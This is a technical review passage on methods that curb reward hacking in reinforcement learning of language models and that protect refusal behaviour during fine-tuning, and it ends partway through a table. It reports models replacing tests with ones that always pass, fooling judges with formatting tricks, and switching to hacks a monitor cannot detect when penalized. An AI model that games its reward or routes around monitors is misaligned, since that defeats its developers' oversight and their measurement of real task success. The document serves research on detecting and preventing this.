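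### Projecting onto trusted directions

Deng and colleagues restrict the direction of the updates instead of the distance the policy moves. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on clean examples, and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
2. Decompose ΔW by SVD, and keep the first K output directions u₁ to u_K with their strengths σ₁ to σ_K.
3. Give each direction a weight αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K).
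4. During reinforcement learning, replace the gradient G of each matrix with U Λ Uᵀ G, where the columns of U are the trusted directions and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the weights αᵢ.

Without Λ, this would be the ordinary keep rule. Suppose K = 2 and the strengths are 3 and 1, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If a gradient has a component of 4 along each trusted direction and another 4 outside them, both rules remove the outside component. The ordinary rule keeps the trusted components at 4 and 4, while the weighted rule reduces them to 3 and 1.

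The idea came from comparing one training run that learned to hack with one that did not. For each weight matrix, Deng and colleagues took the leading direction of the total change by step 20 and by step 80, and measured the cosine similarity between the two directions. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in the clean run. In the hacking run it was roughly 0.2 lower for nearly all types of matrix, and it fell below 0.1 in some layers. Hacking and a change of direction therefore occurred together in this one pair of runs, but the comparison does not show that the change of direction caused the hacking, or that a few supervised steps find the directions a clean reinforcement learning run would follow.

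The projection acts only on the output side, so it limits what an update can write but not which inputs trigger it. If the clean examples taught the model to state a final answer, an update that makes it state whatever answer the loophole supplies could lie entirely within the trusted directions.

### Measuring the result with the loophole removed

Deng and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 24,000 maths problems. The prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the proxy reward without solving the problem. They measured the true reward by evaluating the model without the loophole, so that only real solutions counted.

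Under ordinary training, the proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The next table shows the true reward. Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) both favour solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect.

| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
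| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All the runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which evidently was not enough to prevent the collapse. After two epochs (passes through the data), the projected runs still scored 0.51 to 0.53, while the others scored zero.

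With K = 5 and K = 10, however, the method only delayed hacking until about step 200. If the stated batch size counts answers, with eight per problem, an epoch takes about 95 steps, so the table's last column shows the model at about step 190, just before the hacking began. Only the run with K = 1 kept its proxy reward below the hacking level for all 400 steps.

Deng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger K allows more learning but also more ways to reach the loophole. The times at which the runs began to hack make the effect on hacking clear, but the evidence for the effect on learning is thin. The projected runs' peak true rewards differ by at most 0.019, and if the true reward is the share of 1,498 held-out problems solved, each has a standard error of about 0.013.

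Evaluating a model without the loophole shows whether it can still do the task, but not how often it would cheat if the loophole were there. A model could keep all its skill and still use the loophole whenever it could. It is therefore best to measure both skill and how often the model cheats, as several of the experiments below do.

### Two gaps in the evidence for projection

First, the comparison does not include a random subspace of the same rank. In a matrix with 2,000 outputs, ten random directions would capture on average about 0.5% of the gradient's squared length. Projecting onto them would slow all learning, including learning to hack, so it might also have kept the true reward near its starting value. The table gives no score for the untrained model, so it does not show how much the projected runs learned.

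The other gap is that the weights αᵢ add up to 1, so they average 1/K. With K = 10, the method shrinks the trusted part of the gradient about tenfold on average, which under plain gradient descent acts much like a lower learning rate. This shrinkage can't fully explain the delay in hacking, because the delay was longest with K = 1, where the only weight is 1. But it confounds the comparison between ranks, and a baseline with a lower learning rate would help measure its effect.

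The optimizer matters here too. Deng and colleagues do not name theirs, but their learning rate of 0.00001 is typical of Adam. Adam's rescaling would cancel most of a constant shrinkage and also let updates move outside the trusted subspace. For K = 1, if the entries of the trusted direction follow a bell curve, about 36% of the squared length of Adam's first step would lie outside that direction.

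### Why the warm-up data must be clean

The trusted directions depend on the examples that produce them, and even a small amount of bad data can matter. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model and, as is common, kept only those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were hacks, because the stronger model sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution.

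They fine-tuned models on this data before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack before, now did so on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked. When they removed the hacks from the data and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the best result of any remedy they tried.

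These experiments used ordinary training, so they do not show how contaminated data would affect a trusted subspace. A rare hack might leave little trace in the top few directions. But with either ordinary training or a trusted subspace, the main risk is that some examples may teach the hack if the same flawed reward selected them. Khalifa and colleagues recommend checking the fine-tuning data against the true reward once, before training starts, which takes much less work than checking every answer during reinforcement learning.

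Estimating directions during training adds another source of error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests a projection meant to correct hacking without slowing the growth in accepted answers. The projection needs the gradient of the reward, which has to be estimated from sampled answers, and it came closer to its intended effect with larger samples. The test used the exact gradient of hacking, which would rarely be known outside an experiment.

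### Favouring flat optima

Gradient regularization needs no clean examples and no trusted directions. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, so training maximizes

J(θ) − γ ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the penalty's strength. Near a peak, the gradient's length is roughly the curvature times the distance from the top. At the same distance, a peak ten times as sharp therefore incurs a hundred times the penalty, and training tends towards flatter peaks.

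Their argument that flat peaks have more accurate rewards goes as follows. If a peak is flat, small changes to the weights barely affect the proxy reward. Small changes to the weights also produce slightly different answers, so similar answers must be getting similar rewards. Now suppose the true reward changes smoothly, by at most Lδ between two answers at distance δ. If the proxy reward differs by more than K between two such answers, and K is greater than Lδ, some of that difference must be an error. The paper turns this into a lower bound:

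excess loss ≥ 2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P

Here σ is the logistic function, and P is the probability that two sampled answers form such a pair. The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy reward predicts people's preferences than the true reward does. With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.2, for example, the bound is about 0.22 × P.

The argument relies on assumptions that language models do not meet. It treats answers as points in a continuous space, with the policy's choices normally distributed around a mean. It also assumes a measure of distance under which the true reward is smooth, although changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong. The argument covers only errors that create sharp peaks in the proxy reward. If the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region, the paper warns that the penalty might lead training towards the error.

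The optimizer estimates the penalty's gradient by taking a small trial step along the reward's gradient, measuring the gradient again and using the difference. On the paper's hardware, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the added time was comparatively small.

The clearest experiments train Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one version a fixed rule checks the answer, and in the other a small language model judges it. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

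| Method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty helped the larger model when it was trained with the judge, where unrestricted training nearly destroyed its ability to solve problems. The smaller model had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. With the rule, which is much harder to cheat, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. Gradient regularization did best in all four cases. Without it, the gradient grew longer just as hacking began, so gradient length may also serve as a warning sign.

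Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on preferences between answers to general instructions. They tuned the strength of each penalty separately. A 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so this is a weaker test of the true reward than the maths problems.

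A related method, reference resets, keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the frozen reference with the current policy. In a summarization task scored by a separate reward model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the KL penalty instead did not work as well. The paper attributes the gain to training for longer between resets, since the gradient shrinks only after the reward has levelled off. On the largest Qwen model in that task, resets made little difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

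Gradient regularization did much worse in the experiments of Deng and colleagues. It slowed the collapse but ended with a true reward of 0.00, possibly because their loophole creates a broad peak. If a prompt makes the reward available without any reasoning, many slightly different policies can receive it, and small changes to the weights would not break the hack. A hack that relies on one odd pattern of brackets to fool a judge is closer to the sharp peak that the theory describes. The baseline may also have been too weak, as Deng and colleagues do not report how they tuned it. Measuring the sharpness of both hacks in the same way would help to decide between these explanations, but nobody has done so yet.

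### Sending detected hacks to removable weights

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) mask gradients using a monitor that catches only some reward hacks. They also show how the more obvious use of such a monitor, lowering the reward whenever it raises a flag, can fail.

They freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, called the retain and forget adapters. Both are active while the policy writes its answers. If the monitor does not flag an answer, the update changes both adapters. If the monitor flags it, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. The monitor never changes the reward. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

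Adam's rescaling would partly cancel the masking, so the method calculates Adam's divisor from the unmasked gradient. Because the retain adapter must eventually work alone, the method also trains it alone on a separate task without loopholes.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on a version of Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle. The policy could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the rule that each number may be used only once, or substitute an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first. To make exploration more consistent, the researchers started from a model that had been fine-tuned on Khalifa and colleagues' contaminated data and already hacked 4.7% of the time.

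Without any remedy, the policy replaced the test in most of its answers. With a penalty for flagged answers, it stopped doing so and instead removed the number rule in about 26% of answers. The monitor would have reported no hacks. With gradient masking, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers during training, but deleting the forget adapter reduced every type of hacking to nearly zero. On puzzles with no loophole, the final model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

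In the paper's most important control, both adapters learned from every answer and the researchers still deleted one. The model solved as many puzzles but hacked in about 22% of its answers. The masking therefore removed the hacks, since adding and deleting neurons alone was not enough.

Ward and colleagues suggest that the undetected hacks never appeared because the detected one already earned the full reward. Removing the number rule as well as replacing the test would add no reward, so training does not reinforce it. If a penalty takes away the first hack's reward, the second hack would increase the reward, and training could reinforce it. This explains why the remedy leaves the detected hack available during training.

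The effect of a penalty depends on which hacks the monitor can detect. Khalifa and colleagues also penalized hacks, but their detector caught every one. Hacking fell below 20%, the true reward kept improving, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. When the detector catches every hack, a penalty is simpler than masking and probably teaches the task better.

Ward and colleagues found similar results in six toy environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" and "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor caught every such word except "indeed". Under a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. However, without the separate training of the retain adapter, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the environments. If the full policy comes to produce only hacks, there are no honest answers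 left to reinforce. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and are lost when it is removed. The researchers chose environments where penalties fail, so the results do not show how often penalties fail in ordinary training.

### Editing the reward model

Projection can also be applied to the reward model. This is usually a language model that converts an answer into a vector h and calculates the reward as w · h, where w is a fixed output vector. If hacked answers differ from good ones along certain directions of h, projecting those directions out of w means the reward no longer depends on them.

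Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, estimate these directions from pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is good and the other has a similar length and style but contains a flaw, such as an invented legal authority or a missing caveat. For each type of flaw, they take the pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the flawed answer, and average the difference in h. An SVD turns the resulting directions into a set U at right angles to one another, and the edit is

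w_new = w − α U Uᵀ w

No training is needed. With α = 1, this is the ordinary removal rule applied to w.

The method improved all eight tested reward models on the types of flaw it targeted. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer in 46.5% of pairs before the edit and 82.9% after it, while fine-tuning on the same kind of pairs reached at most 54.3%. Five models also improved on types of flaw that the edit did not target, while three got slightly worse on them.

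The chosen α was greater than 1 for every model, ranging from 1.1 to 2.5. At α = 2.5, the edit reverses the part of w along the hacking directions and makes it 1.5 times as large, so the model penalizes features it used to reward. This may help on a fixed set of flawed answers, but the features also overlap with general polish and elaboration, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40. A policy trained on the edited reward might therefore learn to write badly. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on any of their edited models. Their results show that the edited models rank a fixed set of answers better, but not whether they would withstand an optimizer searching for new mistakes.

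In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a model that has already learned to hack. They compare its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning and reconstruct a reward that would explain the difference. They then split this reward into features, identify those that are unusually strong in known hacks, and retrain the model on the rest. Both methods need examples of the hack, so neither can remove a feature that nobody has noticed.

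*From Rebound to Remedy* changes how much the policy learns from each answer, without changing the reward model. It scores the policy's internal activations along a direction associated with hacking, and weakens updates towards answers that score above their group's average. It gives no bonus to answers below the average, because a bonus would encourage the policy to lower its score by disguising the hack.

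### Testing an update before accepting it

Modification-Considering Value Learning, a method by Opryshko and colleagues, filters the experiences an agent learns from. It applies to agents that store their experiences and learn an estimate of future reward. For each new experience, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the experience and one without. A frozen copy of the agent's current reward estimate then scores both. The agent keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score.

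In one test, an agent is meant to push a box up, but a cell at the bottom of the grid gives a spurious bonus of 5. The agent has already learned that moving the box up is worthwhile. A copy of the agent trained on the bonus starts pushing the box down. The frozen estimate, not yet trained on the bonus, gives the copy a lower score, so the agent discards the experience.

If the frozen estimate is within ε of the true reward for both copies, the estimated difference between them is off by at most 2ε, so accepting an experience can never make the forecast policy worse by more than 2ε. To make ε small, the agent needs initial data without hacks. In the box task, 300 steps of training on such data were enough, but without any, the method hacked as much as ordinary training did.

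A check for reward hacking has to look more than one update ahead. When the researchers compared the agent before and after a single update, the check was unreliable because one update barely changes behaviour. By the time the behaviour had changed, the agent's estimates already favoured the hack. Anyone who screens updates one at a time may face the same problem.

Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Nobody has shown that it works for language models, where training two copies for every new answer would take a lot of compute. It also cannot reject a hack that already scores well under the initial estimate.

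### When a frozen yardstick goes stale

Trusted directions, an edited reward model and a frozen estimate all rely on earlier measurements. Those measurements can become inaccurate as training changes the model, and an optimizer will exploit the errors if doing so raises the score.

A geometry problem gives an unusually clear example because the true value can be calculated. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (Tang, 2026) looks for the largest solid body that can pass through a corridor with two right-angled turns. The optimizer adjusts a path specified by 512 positions. To find the body's volume, a program adds positions between these and cuts away any material that would be outside the corridor at any of them. Recomputing the added positions at every step would be awkward, so at the start Tang fixed the rule for adding them.

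The optimizer then moved the 512 positions about 30% further apart. The fixed rule now checked too few positions in between, so it cut away too little material. The frozen objective rose to 1.890, but the volume was 1.841 when Tang recomputed the intermediate positions from the same path, so the body had not improved as the objective indicated.

Recomputing the rule every 25 steps, or every 45 minutes if that came sooner, reduced the average error from 0.049 to 0.000025. But the optimizer could also exploit other fixed parts of the calculation. In a later run, the measured volume rose by 0.0040 on a coarse grid but by only 0.0005 on a grid twice as fine. Tang now optimizes on the finer grid and checks the result on an even finer one.

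Opryshko and colleagues saw the same failure in reinforcement learning. They removed the check on new experiences and trained agents on a reward model frozen after the initial data. In five of seven tasks, these agents performed as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in a task where the frozen model contained errors, the agent learned to hack the reward and its true performance fell sharply. In one run with a simulated robot, the predicted reward rose far above anything the robot could achieve, and its true performance collapsed.

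The reference for judging changes is harder to update in reinforcement learning than in geometry, where Tang could return to an exact rule that the optimizer could not influence. A reward estimate or a set of trusted directions has to be updated from data. If that data comes from a policy that has begun to hack, the update will make the hack look normal. Modification-Considering Value Learning reduces this risk by updating its estimate only with experiences that have passed the check. Deng and colleagues report early success with updating the trusted directions during training. For that to be safe, the new directions should come from another round of fine-tuning on clean examples, starting from the current weights, and not from the policy's recent updates.

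## Fine-tuning: protecting safety behaviour while a model learns a new task

Ordinary fine-tuning has no reward to hack, but it can still damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people then fine-tune those models on maths, medical questions or their own documents. The loss on the new data does not penalize an update that breaks refusals.

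### Why harmless data weakens refusals

In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 random examples from general instruction datasets. Before training, the model complied with 3.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test. This rose to 18.5% after training on Alpaca examples and to 51.0% after training on Dolly examples. But the older Llama 3 complied slightly less often on one of three tests after training on Alpaca.

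They then looked for the harmless examples that most damaged safety. They recorded the model's activations for a set of harmful requests, once with compliant answers and once with refusals, and scored each harmless example by how much closer it was to the compliant set than to the refusals. Training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores raised compliance to 39.0%, and training on the 1,000 with the lowest scores reduced it to zero.

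A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a request has two features: whether it asks for instructions, and whether its subject is dangerous. A harmless request for instructions is (1, 0) and a dangerous one is (1, 1). The model adds the features, weighted by w1 = 2 and w2 = −3, and answers if the total is positive. It answers the harmless request (total 2) and refuses the dangerous one (total −1). Fine-tuning on harmless requests that always get a full answer raises their total, say to 3.5. Only w1 affects that total, so w1 rises to 3.5 and w2 stays at −3. The dangerous request's total therefore rises to 0.5, and the model now answers it.

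In a linear model like this, training on one input shifts the total for another in proportion to their dot product. Harmless examples whose internal representations resemble those of dangerous ones therefore do more damage, which fits the ranking experiment. The table shows what the defences in this section would do in this model at full strength.

| What training may do | w1 | w2 | Harmless total | Dangerous total |
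|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Change anything | 3.5 | −3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Freeze the danger weight w2 | 3.5 | −3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Move only along the direction of earlier safety training (w2) | 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Remove the part of each update that weakens the refusal | 3.5 | −4.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Freeze the sum w1 + w2 | 3.5 | −4.5 | 3.5 | −1 |

### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

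SPPFT freezes a band of middle layers. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as finding the layers critical for safety and protecting them during fine-tuning. The choice of middle layers has some independent support. Li and colleagues scaled the weights of each layer from the 11th onwards up and down by 10% or 20%, and counted how often the model refused. The 13th layer had the largest effect in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B. However, fine-tuning can still change the frozen band's inputs by changing the layers before it (see the section on choosing parameters).

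An older test shows that freezing weights can do little to protect safety behaviour. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the individual weights of Llama2-7B-chat by their importance to refusals. They then froze the top-scoring weights and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that the model then answered.

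| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights more than halved compliance after 10 examples, but after 100 examples it changed compliance by only five requests. The test had no random mask for comparison, so even the benefit at 10 examples might come from training fewer weights.

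Wei and colleagues infer that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights, but they do not trace any. The explanation may be simpler. In the small model above, freezing w2 fails without any new pathway, because w1 grows until it outweighs w2. Their score may also matter, since it estimates the effect of removing a weight, not of adjusting it.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, had more success freezing weights in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. With nothing frozen, the model complied with 53.8% of harmful requests, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around refusals). Compliance fell to 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen, 21.4% with 30% and 18.4% with 50%. Their method ranks weights by the size of the gradient on examples of refusals, which measures how sensitive the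 loss on those examples is to a small change in each weight.

The benefit depends on which weights are restricted. Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, which freezes neurons that matter for safety. It did worse than unrestricted fine-tuning on all six of their main chat models. On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% without it. They chose a separate learning rate for each method, which may account for part of the gap.

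### Staying near the direction of earlier safety training

Many developers publish both a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned model, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's gives a matrix D for each layer, which shows how the further training changed that layer. Two methods use D as a guide, so neither needs safety data.

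In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024) apply the correction after fine-tuning. They project each layer's finished LoRA update onto the subspace defined by D, and replace the update with its projection only if the two are too dissimilar. They report that a model fine-tuned on purely malicious data stayed about as safe as the original aligned model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, argue that correcting layers separately after training disrupts what the model has learned. They add a penalty during training:

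L = L_task + λ ‖(I − C) ΔW‖², where C = D (DᵀD)⁻¹ Dᵀ

C keeps the part of the update ΔW that lies along D, so the penalty applies to the rest. The paper describes the safe region as a narrow basin, where a model can move far along D but soon becomes unsafe if it moves perpendicular to D.

In their main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, some of them deliberately harmful. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to new malicious requests. Task accuracy is an average over five mixtures.

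| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.4 | 17.6 | 46.8 | 83.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 81.0 |
| AsFT | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 83.8 |

AsFT is clearly the best of the three when the data is contaminated. Clean data caused almost no damage, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the methods work in that case.

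The evidence for the narrow basin is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues point out that updates from harmful training are almost at right angles to D, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. But random updates are too, at 0.0085, with less than 0.01% of their squared length along D. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly any two directions are close to perpendicular, so useful updates are probably almost perpendicular to D as well. If so, the penalty applies to nearly the whole update, and AsFT works much like the plain distance penalty described earlier. The formula also fails if D is a square matrix of full rank, because C is then the identity matrix and the penalty is always zero. An engineer must therefore treat D as a single direction or reduce it to a few.

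Kim and colleagues retested AsFT on maths problems, training all the weights instead of an adapter. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut compliance from 20.8% to 5.3%, but also cut accuracy from 41.2% to 19.7%. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 36.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it neither reduced accuracy nor improved safety. A penalty that slows all learning would be expected to produce these results, although a smaller λ might have suited the new setting better.

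### Four tests for a safety subspace

Safe LoRA and AsFT assume that D marks out directions specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five open models with up to 7 billion parameters, using both D and a second matrix obtained by training a base model only on safe replies.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned models separately on 20,000 maths problems and 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the leading directions of D. These directions captured the same share of both updates, and random directions captured that share too. Directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful update. As mentioned earlier, the leading directions influenced behaviour more than random ones did, but the difference was sometimes small. On Llama-3.2 1B, with three-quarters of the directions kept, harmful training gave a harmfulness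 score of 3.66 out of 5 with the leading directions and about 3.55 with random ones.

In the second experiment, the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, 20% harmful answers and 80% maths, and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting update. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5 3B as the researchers restored more of the update. The last two columns express each result as a share of the full change.

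| Directions of the update kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness (1–5) | Share of maths gain | Share of added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.64 | 1.58 | 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 1.69 | 33% | 42% |
| 75% | 0.68 | 1.76 | 58% | 56% |
| All | 0.73 | 1.99 | 100% | 100% |

At every filter setting, the model kept about as much of the harmful behaviour as of the maths ability.

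The third experiment measured how far the main directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). The largest overlap was between maths training and harmful training, even though harmful training reverses safety training and might be expected to share more directions with it. In the models trained only on safe replies, the largest overlap was between maths training and safety training. All the overlaps were larger than expected by chance.

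The fourth experiment made the same comparison for activations, using 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths prompts.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change to the weights along the leading directions has a large effect on behaviour. Training uses these directions whatever the model is learning. Keeping more of them therefore increases both usefulness and harmfulness, and removing them reduces both.

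However, these projections treat both directions along a line the same. In the small model, a filter that removes all movement along the line of w1 + w2 stops the sum from rising, which would weaken the refusal, but also from falling, which would strengthen it. The experiments therefore leave room for methods that distinguish between the two directions.

### Removing only the part that weakens refusals

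*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduces a method called SafeGrad, compares two gradients at each step: g_user from the new task and g_align from a safety objective. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the task would harm safety, and the method removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

If the dot product is zero or positive, g_user stays as it is. The final update also adds a multiple of g_align.

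In the small model, the task pushes the weights along (1, 0) and safety pushes them along (−1, −1). Their dot product is −1, and the correction changes the task's push to (0.5, −0.5). Training can still raise the harmless total, but w2 now falls as fast as w1 rises, so the model still refuses. This holds exactly only in a linear model. In a real model, the correction protects safety only for a small step, and only as measured on the batch of safety examples used to compute g_align. If the model already refuses nearly everything, g_align may also be very small and its direction mostly noise.

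ASCENT applies a similar rule to each weight matrix, with several directions at once. It measures safety by the score that a separate classifier gives the model's replies to harmful prompts, and estimates the gradient of that score. An SVD of the gradient gives pairs of directions uᵢ and vᵢ with strengths σᵢ. For a task update ΔW, the quantity

cᵢ = uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ

measures movement along pair i, and the predicted change in safety is the sum of σᵢcᵢ. If cᵢ is zero or positive, the method leaves it alone. If it is negative, the method replaces it with

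cᵢ / (1 + λwᵢ²)

where wᵢ is σᵢ divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared strengths. Every 16 training steps, ASCENT estimates the gradient again and adds a small update that makes the model safer.

The next table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests after learning four tasks. The fourth row is a control with the same kind of safety updates on the same schedule, but with unfiltered task updates.

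| Method | Summaries | News topics | Maths | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before fine-tuning) | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.5 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 31.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 28.0 | 33.5 | 26.5 | 28.0 |
| Safety updates, no filter | 19.5 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| ASCENT | 9.0 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

Across four models and these four tasks, Safe LoRA and three other methods with fixed constraints never brought compliance below the original model's rate. ASCENT brought compliance well below that rate, partly because it also trains the model to be safer, so its results do not show the effect of a restriction alone.

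The control is meant to separate the two effects, and the filter appears to matter a great deal. Across the two models tested this way, safety updates without the filter lowered task scores by an average of 6.6 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while ASCENT raised them by 0.9. But the filter is weak at the published settings. Because the squares wᵢ² add up to 1 and λ is 1, it removes at most half of a harmful component, and would remove only 3% if all 32 strengths were equal. It is hard to see how such a weak filter could have such a large effect, and the result needs replication.

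The tests also left out the benchmark's harmless prompts. A model that complies with 2.5% of harmful requests may have started refusing harmless ones too, and this would not show up in the four task scores.

Qi and colleagues also checked how well the gradient predicts changes in safety. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.84 at the update size they use and 0.68 at twice that size. Recalculating the gradient every 24 steps instead of every 16 raised compliance by 3.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the task. The longer interval also means fewer safety updates, so the increase is not all due to an outdated gradient.

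### Rotating the weights before freezing

The last row of the small model's table froze the sum w1 + w2, which is neither of the original weights. The method of Kim and colleagues, WSR-Tune, looks for such combinations in a real model. They collect the activations entering a layer while the model processes harmful prompts followed by refusals, and store them as the columns of a matrix H. The decomposition

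HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ

gives the input directions along which these activations are strongest. They then replace the layer's weights W with W̃ = WU, so that each column of W̃ responds to one of those directions. The model computes the same function as before. They score each entry of W̃ by the size of its gradient on the safety examples, freeze the top 10% in each layer and train the rest.

Freezing a whole column of W̃ would be equivalent to the input-side projection described earlier, while freezing single entries is more selective. The optimizer works directly on the rotated weights, so Adam's rescaling cannot change the frozen ones, although weight decay still could.

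| Llama-2-7B-Chat after learning maths | Compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Freezing the top-scoring weights | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| Freezing the top-scoring weights after rotation | 6.9 | 39.0 |

Ordinary freezing provides 84% of the improvement. Rotation lowers compliance by another 2.3 points. It also lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, but that difference is within sampling error for a test of 1,319 questions.

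Freezing 1% of the rotated weights gave 6.8% compliance and 38.8% accuracy, about the same as freezing 10%. This supports the claim that rotation concentrates what matters for refusals in a few weights. But accuracy did not recover when more weights were free to change, so a lack of free weights does not explain why it fell. Adam takes different steps when the weights are rotated, and a run with rotation but no freezing would show how much of the result comes from this difference alone.

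The gains are smaller on newer models. Compliance fell from 9.3% to 5.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 3.6% to 2.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.4% to 5.0% on Gemma-2-9B. These results don't contradict those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because the methods differ. Ponkshe and colleagues took their directions from differences between models and filtered finished updates, whereas WSR-Tune selects weights by their effect on refusals and restricts them throughout training, so the other weights can adapt.

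### Reading safety scores alongside capability

A defence can look safe because the model has learned very little of the new task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should first fine-tune towards a stated level of task performance, as a practitioner would, and then compare safety. They tested Safe LoRA with four LoRA settings and five training lengths, and selected the best version in two ways. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy followed by the percentage of harmful replies.

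| Model and task | Before training | Most accurate LoRA | Most accurate Safe LoRA | Safest Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, maths | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen-4B, maths | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
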